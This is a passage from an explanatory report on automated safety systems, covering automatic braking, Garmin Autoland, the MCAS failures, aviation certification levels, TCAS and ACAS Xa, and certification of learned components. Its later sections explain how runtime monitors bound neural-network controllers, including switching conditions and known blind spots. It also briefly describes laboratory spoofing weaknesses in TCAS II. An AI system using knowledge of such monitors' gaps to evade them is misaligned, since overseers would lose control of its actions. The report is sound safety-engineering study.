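Automatic braking cannot always wait as long as Auto GCAS does. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, a car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a rate *a* must start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before the predicted impact. At 0.8 *g*, this is 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.4 seconds at 50 mph. An alert driver who can move six feet sideways at half a *g* can still steer clear until about 0.9 seconds before impact at any speed, so at 50 mph the car must start braking while the driver could still avoid the crash by steering.

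At 25 mph, the system can therefore wait to brake until steering could no longer avoid the collision. At 50 mph, it has to brake half a second before that point, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. On these assumptions, a system that must avoid every collision by braking will sometimes brake for drivers who had the situation under control at speeds above about 30 mph.

UN Regulation 152, in force since 2020, requires cars to brake automatically to avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 25 mph. Above that, up to 37 mph, it allows systems that slow the car without preventing the impact. The driver must be able to interrupt the braking. The European Union has required all new cars to brake automatically for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

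The United States has set a stricter standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes a May 2024 rule that requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. The cars must also brake automatically for imminent collisions with vehicles at up to 90 mph and with pedestrians at up to 45 mph, including in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

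On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents this as an extension, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. In the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

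#### False activations

NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it does not yet have a reliable count. Some of the clearest complaints concern heavy trucks. According to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, drivers told regulators that guardrails on curves and shadows from overpasses had set off the brakes. An investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, open since May 2023, began with 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane.

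The eighteen complaints cannot be used to calculate a rate, because many drivers never report an event and the number of miles driven is missing. They do establish the harm more firmly than any single avoided crash can establish the benefit. The results for cars also do not apply directly to trucks, because a truck's weight and load change how it brakes, and stopping one in a traffic lane endangers more people.

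### Landing when the pilot cannot

An emergency landing system takes over for the rest of the flight. Garmin's Autoland, for small aircraft, selects an airport, transmits its planned actions to controllers in a synthetic voice, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. King Air Magazine reports that the FAA first certified aircraft types with it in 2020 and that more than 1,700 aircraft now have it.

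On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Garmin's Autoland system landed it at an airport near Denver. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA confirmed that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that an emergency landing system had activated. Garmin says this was the first time Autoland was used in an emergency, as does McMillin's trade press article, *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*.

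Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado* reports that the automated radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", but the aircraft's operator later said neither pilot was incapacitated. The two pilots were the only people aboard. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* adds that the system started automatically and that the pilots, after some confusion, chose to monitor it instead of disengaging it because flying conditions were complex.

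The flight is good evidence that the system can complete a landing in a real emergency, but weak evidence that it saved lives, because two conscious pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. The announcement was itself a false alert, since controllers had to treat the flight as if nobody aboard could fly it. That was a minor problem compared with doing nothing for a pilot who really had passed out.

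### MCAS: authority without safeguards

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled near a stall. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps up. It gave the pilots no warning, and their manuals did not mention it.

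The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air jet read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS started again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another sensor failure led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines jet, killing 157 people.

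Boeing's first design of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, the company extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In 2020, the US transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it. The new limit applied to each activation separately, so two activations without a correction could move the stabiliser 5 degrees, enough to take it from a normal flight setting to or near its nose-down limit.

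Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds. Its simulator tests did not reproduce all the other effects of a failed sensor, including disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a control column that vibrates to warn of a stall. The NTSB criticised this omission in 2019. On the Lion Air jet's previous flight, the crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches after a third pilot in the cockpit suggested it. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. When they restored the electric trim, MCAS activated again.

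| Fault | Design rule it broke | Change before the aircraft returned to service |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | Confirm the hazard with independent data before acting | The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| MCAS restarted after each correction | The operator's override must last | MCAS activates only once for each high-angle event |
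| Boeing raised its authority without a full reassessment | Keep the action within what the operator can undo, and reassess every increase | Pilots can always overcome MCAS with the control column alone |
| Boeing assumed a prompt, correct response | Test operators with every alarm the fault produces | Crews train in a simulator, and an alert tells them when the sensors disagree |

The FAA cleared the revised 737 MAX to fly in November 2020. The original MCAS design violated the "do no harm" requirement that the F-16's designers had put first, because a faulty sensor could turn a safe flight into an emergency. MCAS may also have prevented some stalls, but those flights would have looked ordinary.

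### Which evidence justifies automatic action

A wrongful activation leaves direct evidence, such as a complaint, a recording or a wreck, but a prevented crash has to be inferred. That inference is much stronger for some of these systems than for others.

The case for letting the system act alone is strongest for ground-collision avoidance in fighters, which triggers so late that individual saves are credible, and for braking to avoid the car ahead, which has a large effect across millions of vehicles. Unnecessary braking would have to be common to cancel out a reduction of nearly half in these collisions, although better counts of it could change where designers set the threshold. Coupled advisories have less direct evidence but add little risk, so it is reasonable to fit them before radar data establish how large the benefit is.

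The evidence for automatic braking is weaker for pedestrians, high speeds and heavy trucks. The case for emergency landing systems is strong when nobody aboard can fly, but a single landing with a conscious crew is not enough evidence to estimate a failure rate or to justify taking control from a capable pilot.

Whether a system should act without the operator also depends on what happens when it detects a fault in itself. MCAS could be made to switch off because the aircraft remained controllable without it. Ground-collision avoidance, automatic braking and coupled advisories can also switch off, leaving the operator with the risk they would face without the system. An emergency landing system cannot switch off halfway down an approach with an unconscious pilot. It has to keep flying after a sensor or computer fails, so it needs backups that the other systems don't.

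## Getting the system approved

To get a system approved, the applicant first lists the ways it can fail and works out the worst that each failure could do. The severity of those effects determines how rarely the equipment may fail and how rigorously engineers must develop its software. For example, an emergency landing system needs backups because everyone aboard may die if it fails, whereas the crew loses only some information if a traffic display fails.

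### Classifying the failures

Authorities sort aircraft system failures into five classes. Each class has a usual probability limit, given here for large aircraft, and a matching design assurance level.

| Class | Typical effect | Usual limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
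| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Under DO-178C, RTCA's standard for airborne software, level D software must meet 26 objectives, level C 62, level B 69 and level A 71. Level C tests must run every statement in the program, and level B tests must also try both outcomes of every decision.

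*Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) gives the FAA's classification for ACAS Xa. An incorrect resolution advisory, such as a climb into the other aircraft, is Hazardous, and so is a missing advisory, meaning one that comes late or not at all when there is a threat. A false advisory is only Major, because the crew leaves its assigned altitude when no aircraft threatens it. Nuisance alerts are not in the classification because the system is working as designed when it gives them, so designers have to control them through the performance standard.

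The FAA was slow to address the missing advisory. Its equipment approvals for TCAS II listed a single failure, loss of the alerting function, and its early installation guidance covered only incorrect and false advisories. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided head-on over Brazil, killing everyone aboard the 737. The Embraer's pilots had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were not working, so neither crew got an alert. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) defined the missing advisory and put more emphasis on unannounced failures. According to Maggard, some applicants and some FAA certification offices continued to rate a silent loss of TCAS II as Minor or as having no safety effect.

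### One failure worked through

Silently losing the ability to issue resolution advisories is a Hazardous failure because it can lead to a missing advisory. The usual limit for Hazardous failures is once in 10 million flight hours, so a unit that fails this way once in every million hours fails ten times as often as the limit allows.

The FAA accepts higher failure probabilities for TCAS II than it normally would for a Hazardous failure, because controllers and the pilots' own lookout may still prevent a collision. If these defences prevented nine out of ten of the collisions that would otherwise follow, a silent failure once in a million hours would carry the same risk as an unmitigated failure once in 10 million hours. The nine out of ten is invented for illustration, and a real applicant should be careful with such a figure. A resolution advisory is needed only after controllers and lookout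 have already let two aircraft get too close, as happened in the collision over Washington, so they are less dependable at that moment than on an average flight.

The relief applies only to the probability. The failure remains Hazardous, so software that could cause it must still meet level B. This matters because the assurance level takes the place of a failure rate, which nobody can meaningfully calculate for most software. A programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, whereas a worn component fails at random.

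How long a silent failure lasts also matters. If the unit tests itself before every two-hour flight, a failure goes unnoticed for an average of one hour, and the aircraft is unprotected for one millionth of its flying time. If only a workshop check every 2,000 hours can find the fault, the average is 1,000 hours and the unprotected share is 0.1%. The world's jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year, so at the European rate of one resolution advisory every 7,200 hours, they would receive about 10,400 advisories a year. They would miss about one a century with the self-test and about ten a year with the workshop check. Most of those ten advisories would have been unnecessary, but the calculation shows why the FAA wants crews to learn of a failure promptly, and why the ACAS Xa standard includes an improved monitor of the system's own operation.

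### Why advice can meet a lower standard than control

When classifying a failure, the applicant can take into account that wrong advice has no effect until someone acts on it, and that person may notice the mistake first. An error that would be Catastrophic in a flight control computer, whose commands move the aircraft at once, may therefore be Minor in a system that only makes suggestions.

The certification credit for leaving the decision to a pilot depends on how much time the pilot has and what else the pilot can consult. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude. The crew can take several minutes to check the recommendation against the flight plan, and can ignore it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the function has level D for this reason. A crew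 that hears "Climb" from a collision-avoidance system has about five seconds to respond, often cannot see the other aircraft and is required to obey. Calling that instruction an advisory therefore does little to lower the required level. The software is assigned level B, one step below the level for systems whose failure could directly destroy the aircraft.

If the applicant overestimates the pilot, as Boeing did with MCAS, the whole classification is wrong.

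The required level also depends on the type of aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure would call for level A.

### From the standard to the aircraft

RTCA's performance standard for ACAS Xa, DO-385, gives manufacturers a common measure of good collision avoidance. It recommends test conditions and methods because the result of a measurement can depend on how engineers make it. Every unit must meet the interoperability provisions, because units from different manufacturers have to coordinate their advisories. For requirements that only reflect the original design, however, a manufacturer may use another method if it shows equivalent performance.

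An installation needs separate approval, for which the applicant must show that the unit works with the particular aircraft's antennas, altimeters, displays and other warnings. The installation must also prevent TCAS II from issuing an advisory that requires a faster climb than the aircraft can achieve, such as when an airliner is heavily loaded.

Operating rules then set the oldest version an airline may use. Europe requires TCAS II version 7.1. The US rule for large turbine-powered aeroplanes allows version 7.0 or later, and also version 6.04A if the unit was installed before May 2003 and can still be repaired. A US airliner can therefore legally fly without the improved reversal logic introduced after the Überlingen collision, although the FAA approved equipment with that logic long ago.

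### ACAS Xa: approved but not installed

ACAS Xa has passed through most of these stages without reaching an airline. MIT Lincoln Laboratory began the research in 2008. RTCA started work on a standard in 2013 and published it in October 2018, and the FAA's Technical Standard Order took effect in February 2020. According to Maggard, no manufacturer had applied for approval under that order by September 2023.

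One obstacle was that an airliner with ACAS Xa could not have met Europe's requirement for TCAS II version 7.1. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepared matching equipment orders, and Regulation (EU) 2025/343 removed that obstacle in March 2025.

No ACAS Xa system had yet entered service when the NTSB reported in January 2026. The board noted that no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep building existing ones indefinitely and would have to switch only if they could no longer get the parts.

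The benefit to any one airline is also modest. If the 65% reduction in alerts applies equally to resolution advisories, a pilot who now gets one about every ten years would get one about every 29 years. That is worth having across a whole fleet, but few pilots would notice it, and an airline would have to pay for new equipment and training. The safety improvement is similarly modest, a 20% reduction in a risk that is already very small. Unless they are required to upgrade or parts run short, airlines will probably get ACAS Xa mainly on new aircraft.

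### Reviewing a table of numbers

The usual software tests reveal little about the quality of ACAS Xa's advice, which can be bad even if the code has no errors. A few test cases can run every line of the code that looks up and interpolates costs while using only a tiny fraction of the entries in the cost table.

The evidence therefore has two parts. The FAA's programme and the standards committee assessed whether the table gives good advice, using the simulations, expert reviews, proofs and flight tests described earlier. They did this once for all manufacturers. Each manufacturer must still show that its own software and hardware reproduce the behaviour that the standard specifies, including that no table entry has been corrupted. DO-178C allows a developer to manage such data separately from the code, but the developer must verify it.

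This arrangement saves each manufacturer from defending the table, but they all share its errors. If the table gives bad advice in some slow encounter, every unit that follows the standard will give the same advice, and both aircraft may be carrying such a unit. Two independent designs would be less likely to share a mistake but harder to coordinate.

The table's origin has also caused confusion about what the FAA accepted. The FAA roadmap says ACAS X uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning, and the NTSB report uses similar language, but the table was computed by optimisation, not learned from training examples. If ACAS X were a learned component, the FAA would already have set a standard for one at level B, which is more than any of the new rules for machine learning would allow. It is safer to treat ACAS X as a precedent for approving logic that no person wrote line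 by line, provided that engineers can recalculate every entry from a stated model.

### Inputs taken on trust

So far, the failures have been inside the equipment or its design. TCAS II also depends on outside signals, and it cannot confirm who sent a transponder reply.

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport received TCAS alerts about aircraft that were not there, and some broke off their landings. At a hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment in a frequency band similar to the one TCAS uses. He added the FAA had previously warned the Navy about the interference.

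The crews received false alerts, which can happen even when nothing aboard the aircraft is broken. The probability limits in the equipment approval cover faults in the equipment, not how often somebody on the ground will transmit on the wrong frequency. The practical remedy is for agencies that test such equipment to coordinate with the FAA and stay off the frequencies that aircraft use.

Deliberate interference is harder to assess. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a notice on two weaknesses in TCAS II that researchers had demonstrated in a laboratory. The first could make non-existent aircraft appear and trigger unwanted advisories. The second could stop a unit from issuing resolution advisories. The agency considered both unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory, because an attacker would need very specific conditions. Upgrading to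 ACAS X or to a newer transponder standard removes the second weakness, but the notice gave no remedy for the first.

An applicant cannot treat an attack like a worn component when calculating the probability of failure. A part may fail at random once in 10 million hours, but an attacker can choose when and where to strike and repeat what worked. Authorities therefore assess security separately from random failures. A judgement that an attack is "unlikely outside a laboratory" depends on the cost and skill required, and both can change during the decades an airliner stays in service.

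ACAS X adds a useful check by comparing the position an aircraft broadcasts over ADS-B with the replies from its transponder. If the broadcast seems invalid, ACAS X continues with the replies alone. The NTSB notes that a traffic display relying only on ADS-B lacks this protection. But because the check uses the transponder replies as its reference, it is much less able to expose a false reply. A faulty altimeter could also put a wrong altitude in both sources.

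Ordinary equipment faults can also corrupt the data. From at least October 2023, the transponder on the Black Hawk that later collided over Washington intermittently used a wrong address instead of its assigned one. Coordination between two aircraft with TCAS II can depend on these addresses, but the helicopter had no TCAS II, so no coordination depended on its address.

A designer could make the system reject more suspicious tracks, but some of those tracks would belong to real aircraft with poor transponders. Rejecting them would replace false advisories, which the FAA classifies as Major, with missing ones, which it classifies as Hazardous. This is a reason to accept a doubtful signal, at least until a second source contradicts it.

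### Why learned components do not fit

Conventional approval relies on a chain of written requirements. Engineers divide what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system, then for each piece of software, and show that every part of the code serves one of them. The FAA roadmap explains that this does not work for machine learning, because a neural network may contain thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. Engineers also have trouble listing the ways the network might fail, because they may be unable to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

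Test coverage also loses its value for neural networks. In ordinary software it matters because an untested branch may hide an error, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, since every input passes through essentially all of the neurons. The evidence has to come from the training data and from measured performance on new data.

To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a learned traffic detector misses fewer than 1 aircraft in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Successive video frames of the same aircraft do not count as separate encounters.

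### What authorities will accept so far

Regulators and standards bodies are working to fill the gap. EASA has proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The FAA has published its roadmap and is negotiating with individual applicants.

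| Effort | Status | Present limits |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025; still a proposal in September 2026 | General specifications, with rules for each area of aviation to follow |
| SAE and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Models trained before use and then frozen; level C at most |
| FAA roadmap | First version published in 2024; a strategy without binding rules | Agreement project by project, beginning with low-risk uses |

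EASA wrote its proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, in particular the part that covers record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. The consultation lasted three months. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

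EASA sorts AI into three levels by the human's role. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. If learned components performed the functions described earlier, a traffic alert would probably belong in Level 1, an autopilot flying an advisory in Level 2, and an emergency landing with an unconscious pilot in Level 3. In June 2026, EASA published further draft technical guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, but EASA will initially accept only models trained offline from labelled examples, and only in components below assurance levels A and B.

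The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE has a similar scope. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers choosing the data, training and testing the model, and installing it on flight hardware. The developer must finally show that the installed model still performs like the trained one, since moving it to a small onboard computer can change its results. The developer cannot use the standard if the safety assessment requires a level above C.

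A learned component could not choose resolution advisories under either approach, because the possibility of an incorrect or missing advisory requires level B, but it could perhaps support a traffic advisory or a less critical warning. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA (2026) lists guidance, research and proposals in its September account of recent work, but no approved product.

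The FAA has gone furthest with the cruising-altitude function from Collins. The company chose this function because an error would do little harm, and replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a small neural network. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results. The two sides then agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance. This established a route to approval for one simple adviser at level D, which is far less critical than a system whose instructions a crew must obey.

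### The objections

The most immediate problem is timing, and EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support EASA's rules. The joint committee began work in 2019 and received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that closed in April 2025. It then planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but by October 2026 EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, listed the end of the year as the target. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors.

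The FAA has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. In meetings with industry, the agency has asked for evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The objection has some merit, since a careful process can still produce a poor model. But tests of the finished model cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, so a reviewer also needs to know how the developer chose the data.

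Applicants fear having to satisfy EASA and the FAA separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, argue that duplicated certification could make learned components too expensive to develop. They have a commercial interest in a single process, but the two authorities do differ. EASA includes ethics and public acceptance in its framework, while the FAA leaves the ethical use of AI outside its roadmap. EASA's guidance uses the term "human-AI teaming", whereas the FAA tells developers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because a crew might otherwise expect it to fail in human ways. One design could meet both sets of expectations, but the applicant would probably have to explain it differently to each authority.

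Researchers are also unsure that the available methods are sufficient. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance but uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. The FAA concedes that the lack of agreed methods discourages companies from bringing products to market. It proposes to gain experience with low-risk functions first. That experience will reveal practical problems with data and documentation, but years of good altitude recommendations will provide little evidence of how a network behaves in a rare conflict.

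### Monitoring after approval

The FAA would apply the existing monitoring programme for other aircraft equipment to a model that stays fixed in service. The manufacturer would watch for poor performance and for operating conditions it did not originally consider. It could use the recorded data to train a better version, but that version would need its own safety assurance before release. A model that keeps learning in flight would be much harder to approve, since no reviewer could examine each version. The FAA treats this as a research problem and suggests it may require new rules, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification.

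EASA's guidance asks applicants to record enough data to monitor safe use, reassess the risks and investigate accidents. EASA also advises other authorities to ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, changes in the incoming data, misuse and cyber threats. The draft joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE focuses more on development. The two organizations treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and the draft excludes learning in service.

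Service records accumulate slowly when the event of interest is rare. A fleet of 50 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would receive about 21 resolution advisories annually. If the share of wrong advisories doubled from 1% to 2%, the fleet would get one about every two and a half years instead of every five. An airline would need many years of records to distinguish that change from chance. Missed hazards are even harder to count, because an aircraft the system failed to detect leaves no record unless another sensor detected it.

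Fleet monitoring can therefore reveal a common fault and support a correction, but it cannot protect the flight on which a rare fault first appears. Protecting that flight requires an onboard monitor that recognises the problem within seconds. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, such runtime monitors are among the methods under study to help applicants meet EASA's requirements.

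## Bounding a learned component with a simpler monitor

Runtime assurance lets engineers limit the harm a learned component does even when they can't explain its mistakes. The component controls the aircraft while a monitor tracks where the aircraft is heading and switches control to a simpler function if the aircraft approaches a hazard. This works only if the simpler function can still avoid the hazard when it takes over, so much of the design effort goes into deciding when to switch.

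### From Simplex to an aviation standard

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) traces the idea to Simplex, an architecture that its co-author Lui Sha described in 2001. A Simplex system has one controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, and another that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe region.

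The complex controller can also be a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system as runtime assurance in which the pilot is the unverified function. That system uses no machine learning, but the paper considers runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of the neural networks themselves.

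The standards body ASTM published a standard for such systems on uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), applies to functions that lack the usual development evidence, such as learned components or parts made for cars. ASTM says it may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft.

ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), a copy marked up to show the changes from 2017, defines each part of the architecture. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA and the FAA, list the analyses an applicant would need. Together they give roughly this division of work:

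| Part | Job | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation | That it performs well enough to be useful |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what it can vouch for | That the data are accurate, available and on time |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and chooses who has control | That it trips early enough in every covered situation |
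| Switch | Passes one function's commands to the aircraft | That it obeys the monitor and causes no dangerous jolt |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | That it works from every state in which it may take over |

Every part except the complex function must meet the design assurance level that the safety assessment requires. The applicant must also show that no single fault can disable both the complex function and the monitor, and that the new parts do not interfere with other systems on the aircraft.

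ASTM counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If a drone has no way to land safely, a monitor that detects an engine fire adds no coverage.

For certification, the simple function is the primary system, even if it rarely runs. Peterson and colleagues quote an FAA example from ordinary aircraft, in which electronic brakes do most of the braking because they perform better, but the mechanical backup is "primary" because it meets the requirements.

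### When to switch

A monitor that waits until the aircraft is unsafe has waited too long. Peterson and colleagues describe three regions, each inside the one before:

- The aircraft is safe now.
- The recovery function, if it took over now, could keep the aircraft safe throughout and bring it to a stable condition within a set time.
- Whatever the complex function does before the monitor can next intervene, the aircraft will still be in the second region.

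The complex function may keep control only in the innermost region. If *x* is the current state, *R* is the set of states from which recovery works, and τ is the longest time before a later decision to switch could take effect, the condition is

$$\text{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq R$$

Here $\text{Reach}_\tau(x)$ contains every state the aircraft could enter within τ seconds under any command from the complex function. If any of these states lies outside *R*, the monitor must switch now.

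The safe-region proofs for ACAS X used similar reasoning but depended on an assumption about how the pilot would fly. With a runtime monitor, the only assumption available about the learned component is that physical limits constrain what its commands can do.

### A taxiing aircraft

Steering an aircraft along a runway is a common test problem for runtime assurance, where the accident to prevent is running off the side. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines cross-track error as the horizontal distance between the centreline and the aircraft's long axis, and heading error as the angle between the two.

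Suppose that an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second with its nose pointing 6 degrees towards the edge. The recovery function brakes in a straight line at 2 m/s², and half a second passes between the measurement and the start of braking. The aircraft travels 5 metres during the delay and 25 metres while braking. With speed *v*, delay *d*, braking rate *a* and heading error θ, the sideways drift is

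$$m = \left(vd + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)\sin\theta = 30 \times \sin 6^\circ \approx 3.1 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor must therefore trip while the outer wheel is at least 3.1 metres from the edge. If it trips at 2 metres, the aircraft will stop with that wheel about a metre off the pavement.

The drift of 3.1 metres is correct only if the learned component holds its heading during the half-second delay. If it can turn the aircraft by 4 degrees per second, the heading error may reach 8 degrees before the brakes act, and the drift grows to 4.1 metres. The switching condition must use the larger figure. A designer can reduce that figure by adding an assured limit on how fast the component may steer.

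Delay and sensor error widen the margin further. The next table returns to the simpler case, in which the heading stays constant.

| Change from the original example | Stopping distance | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 3.1 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 35 m | 3.7 m |
| Heading uncertain by 1 degree | 30 m | 3.7 m |
| Position uncertain by 0.5 m | 30 m | 3.6 m |
| All three of these changes | 35 m | 4.8 m |
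| Speed of 5 m/s, no other change | 8.75 m | 0.9 m |

A wider margin causes more needless stops. Suppose that the outer wheel is 6 metres from the edge when the aircraft is centred, and that whenever the aircraft points 6 degrees towards the edge, its offset from the centreline is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. Suppose also that the component would always have corrected its course without help. The monitor then stops the aircraft on about 0.2% of these occasions with a margin of 3.1 metres, and on about 11% with a margin of 4.8 metres.

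Slowing down reduces the margin far more than better sensors do, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. It also has smaller drawbacks than stopping, which could leave an aircraft on a runway in the path of landing traffic.

### The Collins demonstration

Collins Aerospace built a system of this kind for a US defence research programme. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that estimates the centreline's position from camera images to guide the steering. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this task with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable values. It turns each 360-by-200-pixel image into two numbers, the cross-track error and the heading error.

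Collins did not try to verify its network. It added three independent ways to estimate the cross-track error:

- The preferred monitor adds up velocity measurements from GPS.
- A conventional computer-vision program looks for the painted line. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it can also correct the GPS estimate.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available, starting from their last good estimate.

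A selector uses the monitor whose estimate currently has the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when to resume after slowing or halting.

Several monitors keep the system available when one sensor fails, but the backup estimates can deteriorate quickly. An inertial sensor with a constant error of 0.01 m/s² would put the aircraft's estimated position off by 4.5 metres after 30 seconds. If the safety margin grows to allow for that error, the aircraft will soon have to stop even if the network is steering perfectly.

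Collins tested the system using networks that the company had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. He gives no failure rate or count of needless stops, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can catch this type of error but not how reliably. The tests also put the fault in the network, and a harder test would corrupt the GPS data or the runway map at the same time.

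Another limitation of the demonstration is that its best monitor relies on GPS, so it is unavailable when GPS is poor and the network is most useful. When GPS is good enough to supervise the network, it also supplies much of what the network was meant to estimate.

Collins chose collision avoidance as its next problem. In that design, the network proposes a manoeuvre as a series of five waypoints, and a conventional avoidance function is the backup. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a September 2022 conference paper by Cofer and colleagues on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance. Recovery is harder in the air than on a taxiway because an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and whether a manoeuvre is safe depends on what the other aircraft does.

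### A second network before the fallback

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, NASA researchers He and Schumann tried to reduce unnecessary fallbacks by adding another network. They tested two networks in the X-Plane flight simulator. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors farther out on the opposite side. Both kept the simulated aircraft under adequate control because the steering controller tolerated their errors.

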